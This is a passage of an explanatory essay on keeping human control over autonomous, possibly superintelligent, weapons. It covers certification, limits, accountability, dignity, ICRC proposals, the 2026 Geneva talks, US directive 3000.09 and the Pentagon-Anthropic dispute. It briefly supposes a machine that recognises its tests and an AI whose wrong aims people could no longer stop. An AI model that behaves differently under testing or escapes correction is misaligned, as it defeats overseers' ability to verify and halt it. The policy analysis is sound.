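| Approving each attack | Whether to attack this target now | Approval prevents fewer mistakes |
| Setting limits | The area, period and types of target | Tight limits give up more right attacks, but they still cap the damage from a fault |
| Certification | Whether to use the machine at all | Testers need more trials to detect rare errors |
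| Deciding the war's aims | What to fight for and when to stop | Little, because better targeting does not settle what is worth fighting for |

Human limits can cap the damage a machine does even if nobody understands how it selects targets. A commander might let it attack only armoured vehicles, on one stretch of road, between midnight and four in the morning, and no more than 20 times. If a software update makes the machine mistake buses for armoured vehicles, it can hit at most 20 buses, and probably fewer because the road is quiet at night.

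Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, favours certification. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argues that people who demand human control of each attack overlook how slow and error-prone humans are. She would instead require makers to prove through rigorous tests that a weapon performs better than people would in similar circumstances and can withstand cyberattacks. Certification answers the objection about weak and slow reviewers, because people exercise their control before the weapon is used, when they have time. But it relies heavily on tests, which are much less convincing if the machine can recognise them or has changed since it passed.

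Certification tests can show that a machine often mistakes buses for tanks, but they can't predict that an intelligence file will later be wrong. The power to halt the machine lets people stop its attacks when they discover an error in the file. An army that stopped approving individual attacks could still keep both safeguards and limit where and how fast the machine attacks.

The case for human control is strongest when it comes to deciding the war's aims. A superintelligence might forecast that capturing a city would shorten a war by six months but kill 3,000 people, or that a ceasefire would spare those people but leave the enemy in control of a province. Even if the forecast were perfect, the citizens who have to live with the result would still have to decide whether the province was worth fighting for. They could ask the machine for advice, but if they let it choose for them, they would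 be giving up a judgment about what matters to them as well as a technical task.

### Who answers for a death?

Some arguments for human control don't depend on people being more accurate. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. When an autonomous weapon kills, he argues, it would be unfair to blame the programmers or the commander, because neither can predict everything it will do, and the programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes. The weapon itself can't be responsible because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is unethical.

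The best reply is that commanders are responsible for the risks they choose to take. An artillery officer doesn't know where each shell will land but does know roughly how far shells scatter, and can be guilty of firing them into a crowded town. Similarly, a commander who knows a machine is wrong once in 1,000 attacks is responsible for deciding to use it. This reply is weaker if nobody knows the error rate, or if the machine fails in a way nobody could reasonably have expected.

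Human decisions don't guarantee that anyone will be held accountable for a death, either. People made every important decision before the 2021 Kabul strike, and the Pentagon punished nobody. After a machine's mistake, a state can still investigate, pay compensation and change its rules, although families may reasonably want more.

A powerless reviewer can make responsibility even harder to assign. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If an officer has 20 seconds to approve a target, the commander who set that pace can later blame the officer. Sparrow's argument therefore supports giving clear responsibility to the people who choose the machine, its limits and its pace, rather than requiring someone to sign off on every attack.

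### Can a machine respect the people it kills?

Peter Asaro and Christof Heyns argue that a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity even if the decision is correct. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), Asaro holds that killing can be justified only if a person has considered whether it is right in that case. Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report that machines are not mortal and should not have the power of life and death over people. He thought a person should make that decision and bear responsibility for it.

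On this view, a soldier who shoots an enemy at least recognises that he is ending a human life, while a machine processes the enemy as data. A perfect score on every recognition test wouldn't change that, so the argument would still apply to a superintelligent machine.

In *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?* (2016), the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher replies that the victims of a conventional bomb are hardly better off. A gun crew 20 kilometres away may know nothing about the people its shells kill. People who accept artillery need to explain why a machine that examines each target carefully shows less respect.

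A person decides where to fire the guns, as defenders of human control could point out, but a person also decides where to send an autonomous weapon. The difference is therefore one of degree, and it is greatest when the machine can roam a large area for weeks and choose individuals by itself.

Insisting on human decisions for the sake of dignity also means more civilian deaths if the machine really is better. If human staff would kill 100 civilians in a campaign and the machine would kill 10, human control would lead to 90 more deaths, and most of those 90 people would presumably rather live. Dignity is a stronger reason for human control if the difference is small, and it is no reason to stop a machine from shooting down missiles.

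### Power that nobody can take back

An army that relies on a machine to plan attacks for ten years may lose the people who knew how to plan them without it. Its officers could still have a legal right to switch the machine off, but an enemy could overrun the country while they learned to plan attacks themselves. If the machine's aims turned out to be wrong, the officers might have no safe way to stop it.

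Replacing soldiers also changes who holds power within a country. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have had reason to listen to their citizens partly because they needed them to work and fight. A president with an obedient machine army wouldn't need to persuade thousands of soldiers to fire on a crowd. This danger grows as the machine gets better, because a more capable army needs fewer people.

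Advocates can reply that delay also does irreversible harm, because civilians die in the meantime. A country that keeps its people in charge may also lose to one that doesn't. These replies are strongest against refusing to use the machine at all. Suppose that handing over everything would save 1,000 civilians a year, while keeping a trained staff, a slower pace and an off switch that works would save only 900. Then 100 more civilians would die each year so that the country could still change its mind. That is a lot of deaths, but keeping control may be justified if there is even a small chance of a disaster that kills hundreds of thousands.

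The pressure from rivals is harder to answer, because no country can remove it alone. This is one reason to seek international rules.

### What the Red Cross wants

Since May 2021, the ICRC has recommended that states ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that apply force against people (International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, 2022). It would restrict other autonomous weapons by limiting their targets and the duration, area, scale and situations of their use, and by setting requirements for how people interact with them.

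A superintelligence would affect these two bans differently. The ICRC (2026) describes unpredictable weapons as those "whose functioning and effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted or explained". A superintelligent weapon might fall under the ban on unpredictable weapons because it was so intelligent, even if it rarely made mistakes. Engineers could perhaps make its effects predictable within narrow limits, but people might still be unable to understand how it worked.

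The case for banning weapons that target people rests partly on ethics, so better accuracy would not remove it. According to the Italian research centre L'Osservatorio, humanitarian agencies object mainly to the loss of human agency and dignity and the erosion of moral responsibility. On 3 December 2026, the ICRC's law and policy blog post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* again called for a specific ban on these weapons.

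The ICRC (2025) holds that existing law already strictly constrains autonomous weapons and prohibits some types, but it wants new rules soon to make this clear to developers and users. It cites two successful early bans, the 1868 declaration against certain exploding bullets and the later protocol against blinding lasers, both adopted before armies used the weapons widely.

### Geneva in November 2026

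States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objector can block a proposal. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol at November's review conference. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law was sufficient and raised procedural objections.

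Løvold describes how the majority's proposal grew weaker over the last two days. It began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the mandate was to negotiate "an instrument" that would include prohibitions and restrictions, and states would decide its legal force later. Russia reportedly still objected. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

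The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to draft this instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward", according to JURIST, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Three days later, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put fighting beyond the limits of human control (ICRC, 2026).

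The majority could negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The United States and Russia never joined that treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage other countries from buying them, but it would not directly bind two of the states most able to build them.

States may agree more easily to require an off switch than to require human approval of every attack. In a 2022 paper for the expert group, China defined an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, indiscriminate, free of human control throughout, impossible to stop once started, and able to learn beyond human expectations. A weapon must meet all five conditions to count. A superintelligent weapon that reliably spared civilians would not be indiscriminate, so China's definition would leave it legal even if nobody could stop it.

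### What American rules require

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service explains that people must make broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and the weapon can then choose its targets.

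The American government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the situation. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the new version failed to clear up ambiguities in the old one, including in this provision. If machines became much better than people, officials could use this flexibility to argue that very little human judgment was appropriate.

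The rest of the directive is more specific:

- Testers must check that a weapon works in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt to it, and must test it again if its operating state changes, for instance through machine learning.
- The weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask its operator for more input.
- Senior officials must approve covered weapons before formal development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in an urgent military need.

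These rules rely mostly on certification and limits. They resemble Cummings's proposal, but she would also require proof that the weapon outperforms people. The American government has also made the humanitarian argument, telling other states in a 2018 paper that automated targeting could strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians.

The rules may change. In June 2026, President Trump ordered Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to submit a new version of the directive within 90 days, Breaking Defense reports. Horowitz, who helped write the existing policies as a Pentagon official, saw more continuity than change in the order. But Breaking Defense notes that the effect on safeguards will depend heavily on the new text's details.

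Senators want to put some of the safeguards into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that the Armed Services Committee completed in June. The draft would require ways for operators to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The military would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target and keep a register of failures and near misses. Those records would help investigators find out who was responsible for a mistake. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the government had proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would test these weapons.

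### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised the question of who sets the limits on military use of AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Anthropic later asked how the military was using Claude, and officials worried that the company might object to some operations. The officials asked the companies to allow the use of their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or use in fully autonomous weapons.

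Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he refused autonomous weapons because current AI was not reliable enough to power them, though he said such weapons might prove critical to national defence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he saw a danger to both troops and civilians.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. He defended the demand as a way to stop Anthropic from jeopardising critical operations. *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*, in the conservative magazine The New American, quotes a department memo: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

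On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

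Trump's June order went further than the designation. Freedberg (2026) reports in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that the order requires agencies, with limited waivers, to end contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, said there was "absolutely no question whatsoever" that the order came from this dispute.

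Amodei's argument against autonomous weapons was about "today's" models, so it would no longer apply if a machine became reliable enough. It is much narrower than the ICRC's objection to machines that target people. The Pentagon's argument doesn't depend on reliability, because it is about whether a private company should be able to veto lawful military operations.

The Pentagon and Anthropic each had a point about control. Voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive, which favours the Pentagon. But the government's promise to use AI lawfully protects people only as far as the law does, and American policy doesn't forbid fully autonomous weapons. The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. With a superintelligent weapon, the same ability might let someone correct the machine, so a government that took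 it away from the manufacturer would need its own people who could make those corrections.
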